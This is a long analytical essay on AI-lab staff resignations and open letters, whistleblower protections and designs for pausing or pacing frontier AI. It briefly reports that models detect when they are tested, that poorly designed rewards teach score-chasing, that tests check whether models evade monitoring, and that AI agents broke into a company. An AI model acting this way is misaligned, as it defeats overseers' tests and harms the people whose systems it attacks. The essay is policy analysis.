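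Five of the thirteen signatories still worked at one of the companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed under his own name, and the other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously.

### Sharma's resignation and the letter of July 2026

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 without asking the company to change any particular policy. Reporter.gr (2026), a Greek site relaying The Wall Street Journal, reported that a safety researcher, evidently Sharma, left to pursue poetry and warned that the world was in danger. There is no documented change at the company in response to his departure. That same month, Anthropic replaced its general commitment to pause with weaker promises.

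*Pacing the Frontier*, which employees wrote in July 2026, took almost the opposite approach. It made one narrow request, for US government support in developing ways to slow down.

The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July, the day of publication. It has 1,134 signatories, 867 of whom gave their names. The count reached 1,171 the next day and 1,324 by early August, when Willison recorded it on his blog. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

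About three-quarters of the people who signed the 2026 letter on its first day gave their names, compared with one in five of the current employees who signed in 2024. This may show that people had become less afraid to speak, but the 2026 signatories were also taking less of a risk. The 2024 signatories had accused their employers of silencing staff, whereas Altman told reporters in 2026 that OpenAI had helped to shape the new letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The 2026 letter is therefore a poor test of whether employees can dissent.

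Mowshowitz thinks the letter succeeded because of its careful wording. He argues that because the organisers asked only for preparations, people could sign even if they weren't sure that development needed to slow yet, or disagreed about how bad the danger was. But the companies could also agree without changing what they were doing. In its endorsement, which Mowshowitz reproduces, OpenAI said that the world may need to slow AI development "at some point in the future". Anthropic welcomed the agreement on tools that included "the ability to slow it", while Meta declined to comment, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

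John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at another AI company, signed partly to create "common knowledge". If a thousand people worry in private, each may think the others are calm. Once they sign, they all know that the others worry and that their managers know it too. That could make later action easier even if the government ignored the request.

### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

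Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, so Anthropic lost someone who made its models more capable, while its safety teams were unchanged. He knew first-hand how fast the models were improving, but had less direct knowledge of whether Anthropic's alignment research would keep up.

Two Anthropic employees who did have that knowledge supported him at once, and both kept their jobs at the time. Evan Hubinger, the company's alignment science lead, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers only had methods that could "nudge AIs towards better behavior".

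Hubinger's remark that Anthropic lacked a plan was more pointed than a general warning about AI. Anthropic would also find it much harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled or badly informed former employee when the person in charge of the subject agreed. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit got the public's attention, and Hubinger used voice to confirm the message from inside the company.

Hubinger and Marks probably risked less than they would have elsewhere, because Anthropic's own leaders often describe AI as potentially catastrophic. Neither publicly said that Anthropic should therefore stop.

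The technology reporter Emily Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had frightened people without telling them what to do. That is fair for the general public, but in the thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives at length in Turkish, he urged researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made it easier for American companies to agree on a slower pace. He added that avoiding a global race might take something as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

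### What Coxon's resignation caused

Dario Amodei called for slower progress four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have influenced him, but events in the days before it may have done so too.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Employees publish *Pacing the Frontier*, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a model much more powerful than GPT-6 Astra |
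| 6 September | Pachocki writes that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" given the stakes |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns, and Hubinger publicly agrees with him |
| 10 September | Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announces the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff |
| 11 September | Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind writes that he is worried AI will kill everyone |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Musk agree |

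Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki made the remark reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Altman had already said in July that companies might have to slow down. Nolan reports that by the time Coxon posted, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause some training while they investigated the summer's incidents.

The attack on Hugging Face may also have caused both Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Coxon told The New York Times that such incidents had increased his fears, and Amodei gave the attack as one reason for his change of mind. The close timing of the resignation and the essay therefore doesn't show that one led to the other.

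Still, Amodei went further in September than his company had in July, when it welcomed tools that would make it possible to slow down. He now wrote that companies must slow down. Coxon's post may have affected when he said this and how strongly. It would help to know whether he had already drafted the essay by 8 September, but nobody outside Anthropic does.

There is better evidence that Coxon changed what other employees did. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, staff at several companies responded by urging their executives to pause development. That week, Altman told employees that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Members of Congress from both parties called for investigations or regulation, and Representative Ro Khanna described the outcry as a wake-up call.

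Fortune (2026) points to the public mood to explain why this resignation attracted so much more attention than Sharma's. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google with a warning in May 2023, there was no public backlash to draw on, and in 2024 many people saw the turmoil at OpenAI as an internal company matter. Three groups of pollsters and researchers found that most Americans turned against new data centres only in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma left.

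Opposition to data centres is often about electricity bills and land, so it can't be the whole explanation. Coxon's message was also much plainer than Sharma's, and it came two months after AI agents broke into a real company. A handful of resignations is too few to show how much each of these factors mattered.

### Organising across companies

One Anthropic employee wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", according to The Irish Times. Staff had been meeting since the Hugging Face attack to discuss what to do, and many already agreed development was too fast. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation, said people had kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break".

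A small change can lead many people to speak out in this way. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people in which one person will riot alone, a second will join once one other has started, a third once two have, and so on. All 100 end up rioting. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first riots. The two crowds behave completely differently even though their feelings about rioting are almost identical. Coxon may have had a similar effect by speaking first when many colleagues were close to doing so.

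The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff tries to make such moments last. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", and Mishkin encouraged those who remained in their jobs to ask how to use their leverage. A lasting group could coordinate a threat to leave, which is far more credible from a whole team than from one member. It could also record a company's promises, so that managers couldn't just wait for the anger to pass.

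The best precedent for staff organising is the 2018 campaign by Google employees against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Google then announced that it would not renew the contract. Kate Andrias recounts this in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*. She also reports that in 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the company to refuse classified military work, and DeepMind's British staff decided to unionise, partly over military uses of AI.

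But the Maven campaign had an easier target. Staff named one contract, which Google could give up without changing its main business, and anyone could see whether it had done so. A frontier developer that stopped training more capable models would be giving up its main business. Organisers would probably do better to begin with demands closer to the one staff made over Maven, such as a fixed share of computing power for safety or a published record of rejected safety recommendations.

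Workers in this industry also have little experience of organising. Andrias puts union membership in American professional and technical services at 1.3%, compared with about 6% across the private sector. The usual explanations are high pay and a sense of being on management's side, although she argues that people who chose their careers for idealistic reasons can feel betrayed and act on it.

### Staying to sound the alarm

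Some safety staff say they stay so they can warn the public if the danger becomes acute. In 2025, Joe Rogero of MIRI agreed that someone should be in a position to do this, but doubted that a new recruit would be much use.

His first doubt was about access. Companies fear leaks, so they will let only senior people see the most sensitive work and will tighten the rules as the stakes rise. Marks's remark that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" fits this if senior people worry more because they see more, but senior staff may also include more people who joined early because they were worried. Coxon, however, got worldwide attention after only four months at Anthropic, without revealing a secret. Access would matter much more if the danger were hidden, as with an unreleased model that had begun to deceive its developers.

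Rogero also thought that a whistleblower gets only one chance, because a company that can't legally fire whistleblowers can still move them away from sensitive research. They therefore have to save their warning for the right moment and may wait too long. Pachocki signed the July letter and spoke out again in September, so senior staff can evidently repeat a general warning. But Rogero had in mind people who leak confidential evidence against their employer's wishes, and nobody in these cases did that.

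Objecting inside a company can be risky too. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor other employees can tell who is right, and some employees may decide not to risk objecting themselves.

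Finally, Rogero doubted that there would be one obvious tipping point, and he thought evidence that alarmed an expert might not persuade anyone else. Coxon's account supports him. In a TIME interview, which The Bhutanese reprinted as *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, Coxon said that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He had concluded that AI was speeding up and wasn't under control. Axios reports that one of the changes that worried him was that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them.

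The clear signal in 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face, a specific event with a victim. Insiders then helped the public interpret it by saying that people who built such systems were frightened too. Rogero's argument leaves out this useful role. Insiders can fill it without anyone finding conclusive evidence, but only after an incident that people outside the company hear about, and the next one might be much worse.

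### What the law protects

The United States has no single whistleblower law, and its federal protections for private employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues say it's unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI engineer who had noticed before July that the test environment was weak and told a government agency that it endangered the public. Most state laws protect only people who report a violation of the law, though New York's is broader.

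California has gone further with SB 53, its frontier AI law, which protects staff who report a danger of catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken the law. Federal employees already have protection under that standard, and courts haven't required them to wait for a catastrophe before reporting a danger. The bill would also stop companies from using arbitration agreements signed in advance to keep disputes private.

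Senator Grassley's AI whistleblower bill has wide support but isn't law. His office lists backing from 22 groups. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley tried to rush the whistleblower bill through the Senate in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In late November lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill and hoped to pass it by the end of the year, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

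Such a law would do little for someone like Coxon, who had already resigned and whose post was mainly a statement of opinion. It would help employees who want to report a danger and keep their jobs. That could weaken Rogero's point about having one chance, though a law can more easily prevent a dismissal than make managers keep trusting the person who reported them.

### Who remains when the worried leave

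Hirschman noticed that when an organisation gets worse, the first to leave are often the people who care most about quality and would have complained the loudest if they had stayed, so it loses its best critics when it needs them.

One departure can also lead to others. Suppose a team has ten worried people. The first would stay even with no worried colleagues, the second needs at least one, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs all nine. While all ten are there, everyone is content to stay. Then the first leaves for an unrelated reason. The tenth now has only eight worried colleagues, so the tenth leaves too. The ninth then has seven, one too few, and the departures continue until all ten have gone.

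Departures may have left OpenAI with a smaller share of staff who worry about safety, though nobody has published figures that would show it. Worried staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, and others left in 2024. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2026, partly because of its reputation for safety, according to Reporter.gr. He later said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". One would expect this after several rounds of departures, although OpenAI's chief scientist is an obvious exception to his description.

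When people worried about safety leave other developers for Anthropic, they join the company that already has the most people like them. Anthropic's safety culture gets stronger, and its rivals have fewer people who might object to a reckless decision. Buck Shlegeris argues that the first few safety staff at a careless company matter most. If he is right, these moves leave the world worse off overall, even if everyone who moves is happier and more productive afterwards.

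The loss is different when a capabilities researcher leaves. Coxon's departure may have slowed Anthropic's pretraining very slightly, depending on how quickly the company replaced him. But it also removed a worried person from capabilities work, and his replacement may be less likely to object when the next training run looks dangerous.

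## What a pause would require and what it might cost

Coxon hoped the companies would agree on a slower pace, but they could keep such an agreement only if it specified what had to stop. A pause would apply to training more powerful models, and perhaps to research that makes such training easier. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that if companies stopped building anything more powerful tomorrow, people could still use ChatGPT and Claude as they do now.

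| Design | What stops | Who enforces it | How others could detect cheating | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral stop | One company's training of stronger models | Its own leaders | Leaks, or evaluators inside the company | When its leaders choose |
| Conditional promise | Training at every company that joins, once all have agreed | Each company, under pressure from staff and the public | Shared evaluators with access to training records | When the companies meet an agreed condition, or one breaks ranks |
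| National law | Training above a legal limit in one country | A regulator and the courts | Audits, data-centre inspections, whistleblowers | When the legislature or regulator lifts the limit |
| Treaty | Training above a limit in all member countries, and perhaps some research | Governments, acting on their own companies and on each other | Chip registers, inspections, intelligence | When members agree that development can safely resume |

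### Stopping alone, or promising to stop together

A company can pause without anyone else's agreement. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, describes a "surgical" version in which the leading developer waits until it is about to build something dangerous, then stops and uses its lead for safety work. If the nearest dangerous rival were two years behind, the leader could stop for slightly less than two years and still finish first. But nobody knows how close the danger is, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One of them could therefore stop only briefly if it wanted to stay ahead.

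The protesters outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 asked for a less demanding commitment, a promise to stop if every other major developer stopped. A company that made this promise would give up nothing until its rivals joined. AI company leaders often say they race only because others do. If that is true, they should be glad to make the promise, and if they refuse, they probably have other reasons for racing.

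Turning several such promises into an actual halt is harder, since each company can sincerely wait for the others. The condition can also be vague. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough.

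Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett suggested a firmer trigger in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop the related work and alert the other companies, which would stop too. They would resume once they had adequate protections. This scheme needs tests that a model can't recognize as tests, and 80,000 Hours reports that, about half the time, GPT-6 Astra could tell that it was being tested.

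### What competition law allows

American law makes private agreements of this kind risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back better products looks a lot like one to restrict output. Good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The court held that a profession could not justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

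Felstead lists an agreed pause among the ways companies could cooperate on safety, and argues that even an unfounded fear of legal action can deter them from cooperating. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to clarify what the law allows. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called some forms of coordination on pace "legally challenging" and said they would need government support.

The government could give that support through official guidance, an exemption, or a law that imposed the slowdown directly. Companies can lobby for such a law together, because the courts generally protect joint petitions to government. Competition law is an obstacle to a private deal between companies on the pace of development, but it doesn't justify doing nothing, because a company can also slow down alone or publish its safety methods without an agreement with a rival.

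### A national law

A law would bind even companies that would never pause voluntarily, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by pausing. Congress could, for example, forbid training runs above a certain size and have a regulator inspect data centres and audit developers' records.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Trahan and Obernolte introduced in 2026, is much weaker than that. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as mostly a federal version of state laws that require safety plans and incident reports, with a new power to order an emergency shutdown. Full licensing would apply only to companies with very large revenues and AI budgets. The bill sets no limit on how much catastrophic risk developers may create. It also puts a single Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement and permanently overrides state laws, so if that official did nothing, nobody else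 could act.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees. A government that wanted to impose a pause quickly would need something like an emergency shutdown power, though such a power isn't itself a pause. Neither that power nor a permanent limit would apply to developers abroad.

### A treaty and how to check it

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, is one of the most detailed designs for an international halt. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than $10^{24}$ arithmetic operations and supervise runs above $10^{22}$. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a registered facility that inspectors could monitor.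 The halt would last until developers could proceed safely.

Very large training runs are hard to hide. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says most Claude models released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations. A run of that size completed in 90 days would need about 32,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed, and roughly 45 megawatts. Inspectors could look for such a site in chip sales, power records and satellite images. A run of $10^{24}$ operations would need only about 320 chips and less than half a megawatt, so it could fit in an ordinary building. This is why MIRI wants to track the chips themselves. Sixteen unregistered chips running at the same speed would need about five years to reach the $10^{24}$ limit.

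A handful of factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count new chips fairly easily. They would have more trouble finding chips that companies had already sold or smuggled.

A fixed limit also gets weaker as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a result that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take $10^{24}$ in about four and a half years. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. The research ban may be the hardest part to enforce, because a few researchers can develop an idea without a data centre. Governments would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies.

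Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws on frontier AI mostly assume that larger pretraining runs produce better models. Companies had begun to get better results by letting models reason for longer when answering, and Caputo saw growing evidence that progress from pretraining was stalling. OpenAI's more recent results suggest that this progress has resumed, but the warning still matters for a treaty because inspectors who watched only for giant pretraining runs would miss other ways of making a model more capable.

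Enforcing a pause treaty could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a threat could start a war, so the treaty would be much safer if both leading powers wanted it to work.

### Waiting 14 days, or 90

The pacing proposals of late 2026 are far less demanding than a pause. Daniel Eth, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pacing to refusing to attach a rocket engine to a car already travelling at 65 miles an hour, at least until someone can turn the engine off.

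AI is speeding up its own development. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported in November that METR had found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

A waiting period stops a company from immediately using each new frontier model to build more capable successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. He says even a short wait prevents such immediate use, and that Anthropic may lengthen its own.

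A simple calculation shows what the wait does. Suppose the next model needs 180 days of research at the present speed, and the new model would make that research $m$ times as fast. Staff use their old tools for a wait of $w$ days and the new model after that. The next model then takes this many days:

$$w + \frac{180 - w}{m}$$

| Waiting period | New model doubles research speed | New model makes research ten times as fast |
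|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 18 days |
| 14 days | 97 days | 31 days |
| 60 days | 120 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 135 days | 99 days |

If the new model only doubles the speed of research, Anthropic's 14-day wait adds a week to a three-month cycle. If it makes research ten times as fast, a 90-day wait lengthens the cycle from 18 days to 99. A waiting period therefore slows ordinary progress only slightly but can prevent runaway acceleration, because each generation takes at least as long as the wait.

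The calculation may also explain why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while recommending 60 to 90 for the industry. If its rivals are only a few months behind, Anthropic could lose much of its lead with every new model by waiting 90 days when they don't.

A law imposing a waiting period would need to define "new model" carefully. Otherwise a company could use an unfinished version before the waiting period began, or split one big improvement into several small ones. An embedded evaluator could check for both.

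### Limits based on loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. Loss measures how far its predictions fall short:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that gave two correct tokens probabilities of 50% and 25% would have a loss of about 1.04. Perplexity is $e^L$, here about 2.8, so the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. Better predictions lower both loss and perplexity.

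In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured mainly on the company's own code. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%, but he doesn't know what they will be.

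Pachocki fears that as early as 2027, AI could bring a rush of discoveries about pretraining that alignment research couldn't keep up with. He wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and a milestone developers must reach before they cross it. The milestone might be a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning. But Reuters reports that he doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

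Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing loss figures for successive Claude models. He welcomed OpenAI's openness but argued that loss alone can't contain the risk, because large-scale reinforcement learning makes a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议* reports his comparison of OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's internal version of a capability index from Epoch AI:

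| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement not to go below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also thinks companies could manipulate the measure once it became a target. If a rule limited only pretraining, developers might rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals.

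Kaplan notes that automated scores for misalignment fell as Anthropic's models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A strict limit on pretraining might therefore keep companies using worse-behaved models. But the models have also become better at recognising tests, so he warns that the comparison is hard to interpret.

Pachocki had already conceded that loss doesn't capture the gains from reasoning and that companies measure it on different data. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. A regulator watching only that number would have missed most of the company's progress in that time.

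Kaplan would combine several checks: capability tests after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, embedded evaluators, and a wait before using new models to build their successors. This combination describes the danger better but gives companies more results to argue about. Loss could still be useful as one of these checks, particularly for the sudden advances in pretraining that worry Pachocki.

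### Whether progress would build up behind a pause

Even if everyone obeyed a pause, chip makers might keep producing faster chips and researchers might keep finding better methods. When the pause ended, developers could use all these advances at once. Alexander (2023) describes this as a "compute overhang". The sudden jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, which gives people a chance to find faults in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive.

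A pause can still gain time even if it ends in a jump. Suppose the computing available for training normally grows fourfold a year and better methods triple what each unit of computing can do, for a combined twelvefold gain. During a one-year pause, computing still grows fourfold, but better methods add only 50 percent to what each unit can do, because nobody can test them in large runs. Developers could then make a sixfold jump as soon as the pause ended, but they would still be a little over three months behind where they would have been without it.

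Investors might also buy fewer chips if they couldn't train stronger models on them. The forum user yams makes this argument in *yams's shortform*, noting that data-centre construction has driven both chip production and plans to restart nuclear plants. If the available computing only doubled during the pause, the jump would be threefold and the delay nearly seven months. But companies would still need chips to run their existing products, so spending probably wouldn't collapse.

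Whether a pause leads to a sudden jump in AI capabilities depends on how it ends. A regulator could raise the training limit in small steps and test the models at each one, but a voluntary six-month pause includes no such process. The risk of a jump is therefore a strong objection to the kind of pause that the 2023 open letter requested, and a weaker one to a law or treaty with a gradual exit.

### Careful companies, careless rivals and China

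Alexander also warned that companies that care about safety are the most likely to obey a loosely enforced pause, so their careless rivals would catch up. A national law would solve this within one country but leave open what foreign developers would do. Amodei's worry that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first is the international version of this objection.

Mowshowitz replies that this objection seems to apply only to an American pause that China doesn't join, and he thinks the American lead is large enough to make even that pause less alarming. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. The question is useful because Amodei's other two objections, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, would still apply to such a pause.

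Amodei also supports tighter controls on chip exports. These could protect the American lead and make it easier to slow down, but they might also push China to build its own chip industry, which foreign inspectors would find harder to monitor. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that China has more reason to accept a pause now, while it is behind in chips, than it will have in two years.

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, challenged the comparison of AI development to an arms race in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022). Winning an ordinary arms race gives a country an advantage, but if the winner of an AI race is likely to lose control of its system, neither side benefits from winning. She saw no reason to assume that people in other countries couldn't understand this. She also listed valuable technologies that societies had slowed or avoided, including human cloning,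 nuclear power and geoengineering.

Grace's examples show that societies don't build everything they can. But none closely matches AI, because frontier developers already have popular products and enormous investments to protect. Her argument about races also works only if leaders believe that the winner would be in danger too. A government that expects to control its AI will still see an advantage in finishing first.

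The Trump administration has encouraged companies to regulate themselves, according to ETV Bharat, and the president has said the United States must not lose to China. In September 2025 his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations that the country rejected centralised international control of AI. A year later the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, steps that Amodei welcomed.

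China has been friendlier to international rules. It signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum that year that countries couldn't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes worked. But this doesn't amount to support for a pause, and in August 2025 the government published a plan for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

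Neither the US nor the Chinese government has made a pause its policy, but the two have reached a narrow agreement on AI before. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though they announced no way to verify compliance. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, one reader complained that the essay assumed arms control for AI was impossible without arguing for it. Another asked whether a moratorium was likely while world leaders described AI as a strategic technology they must have. Both readers have a point, because a treaty can be possible but unlikely.

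### Research during a pause, and its end

Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) also argued that a pause would hold back alignment research. Before GPT-3 came out in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on, and she thought they had achieved little. She considered alignment and capabilities work almost inseparable.

This objection was stronger in 2023 than in 2026. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and says that another year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He is arguing for pacing, but researchers could study the same models during a pause. But they would eventually learn less from them, because some dangers may appear only in stronger systems. MIRI's proposed ban on certain research might also stop useful experiments, so a treaty would need someone to decide which experiments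 to allow.

The same problem makes it hard to end a pause. If nobody is allowed to train a stronger model until researchers show it would be safe, but they can't show this without training it, the pause could become permanent. Raising the limit in small, supervised steps could prevent this, provided the tests are good enough to justify each one.

Alexander (2023) used American nuclear power to illustrate how regulation can become close to a ban. He said that no major accident had occurred since the nuclear regulator was created in 1975, and that the country had built no plants from then until 2023. Both claims are overstated, since a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and many plants opened after 1975. But the United States did almost stop ordering new reactors, without passing a law against them.

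A long pause could result in many deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would result in 30 million more deaths. That is a little under 0.4% of the people alive, so the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to save as many people. Someone who puts the total risk at 10% may find that easy to accept for the first year. Each further year is harder to justify if researchers are learning less and less from existing models.

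A legislature could set a pause to expire unless lawmakers voted to renew it. This would keep the pause from becoming permanent by accident, but developers could wait for the deadline and lobby against renewal. People who fear extinction may prefer a pause that is hard to end, while those who expect great benefits from AI will want strict limits on renewing it.

### What this means for someone choosing a job

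The choice between pushing for a pause and doing technical work near the frontier depends less on how likely a pause is than on how much one person can change that likelihood. Still, a researcher who thinks a pause is achievable has more reason to work on politics or verification. If a pause is out of reach, technical work near the frontier looks better, because companies will build the systems anyway.

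Suppose an enforced pause would lower the risk of catastrophe by $g$ percentage points, and someone's political work raises the chance of a pause by $\delta$. That work lowers the overall risk by $\delta \times g$. Suppose also that the same person could do technical work that would lower the risk by $b$ points, but only if no pause came. If the chance of a pause is $p$, political work does more good when

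$$\delta \times g > (1 - p) \times b$$

If a pause has a 20% chance and would lower the risk by 10 points, and technical work would lower it by 0.001 points, political work has to raise the chance of a pause by only 1 in 12,500 to reduce risk as much. Even that may be hard, because many people and companies are trying to influence the same governments, and clumsy campaigning could lower the chance.

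Verification research would be useful with or without a treaty. Engineers who learn how to monitor chips without exposing a company's secrets would make a treaty easier to sign, and without one they could still help check compliance with waiting periods or limits on training. Better tests for deceptive models would help companies that keep building, and governments would need the same tests before they could safely end a pause.

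## Whether safety researchers should stay or leave

Safety researchers at a frontier developer can't treat political and technical work as alternatives as easily as people choosing a first job can, because resigning may affect both. A public resignation might make a pause slightly more likely, but it might also leave the company less careful if no pause comes. Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* (31 October 2026) is about this trade-off.

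### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

Alexander uses "Plan A" for anything that works towards a global pause. The label comes from a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for an agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Alexander's blog, explains that the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips and make sure both knew where all the existing ones were. Since neither trusts the other, the agreement has to be worth signing for each country even if the other tries as hard as it can to cheat.

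"Plan C" is for a world without such an agreement. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes it in roughly these steps:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, the careful companies agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one system safe.
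4. They release it at the last moment before a careless rival catches up.

Under SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", careful companies must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them. Worried employees must resign, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, even if they think their employer is better than its competitors. Worried countries must ban or heavily restrict AI progress whatever other countries do. Alexander complains that people who make these demands have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

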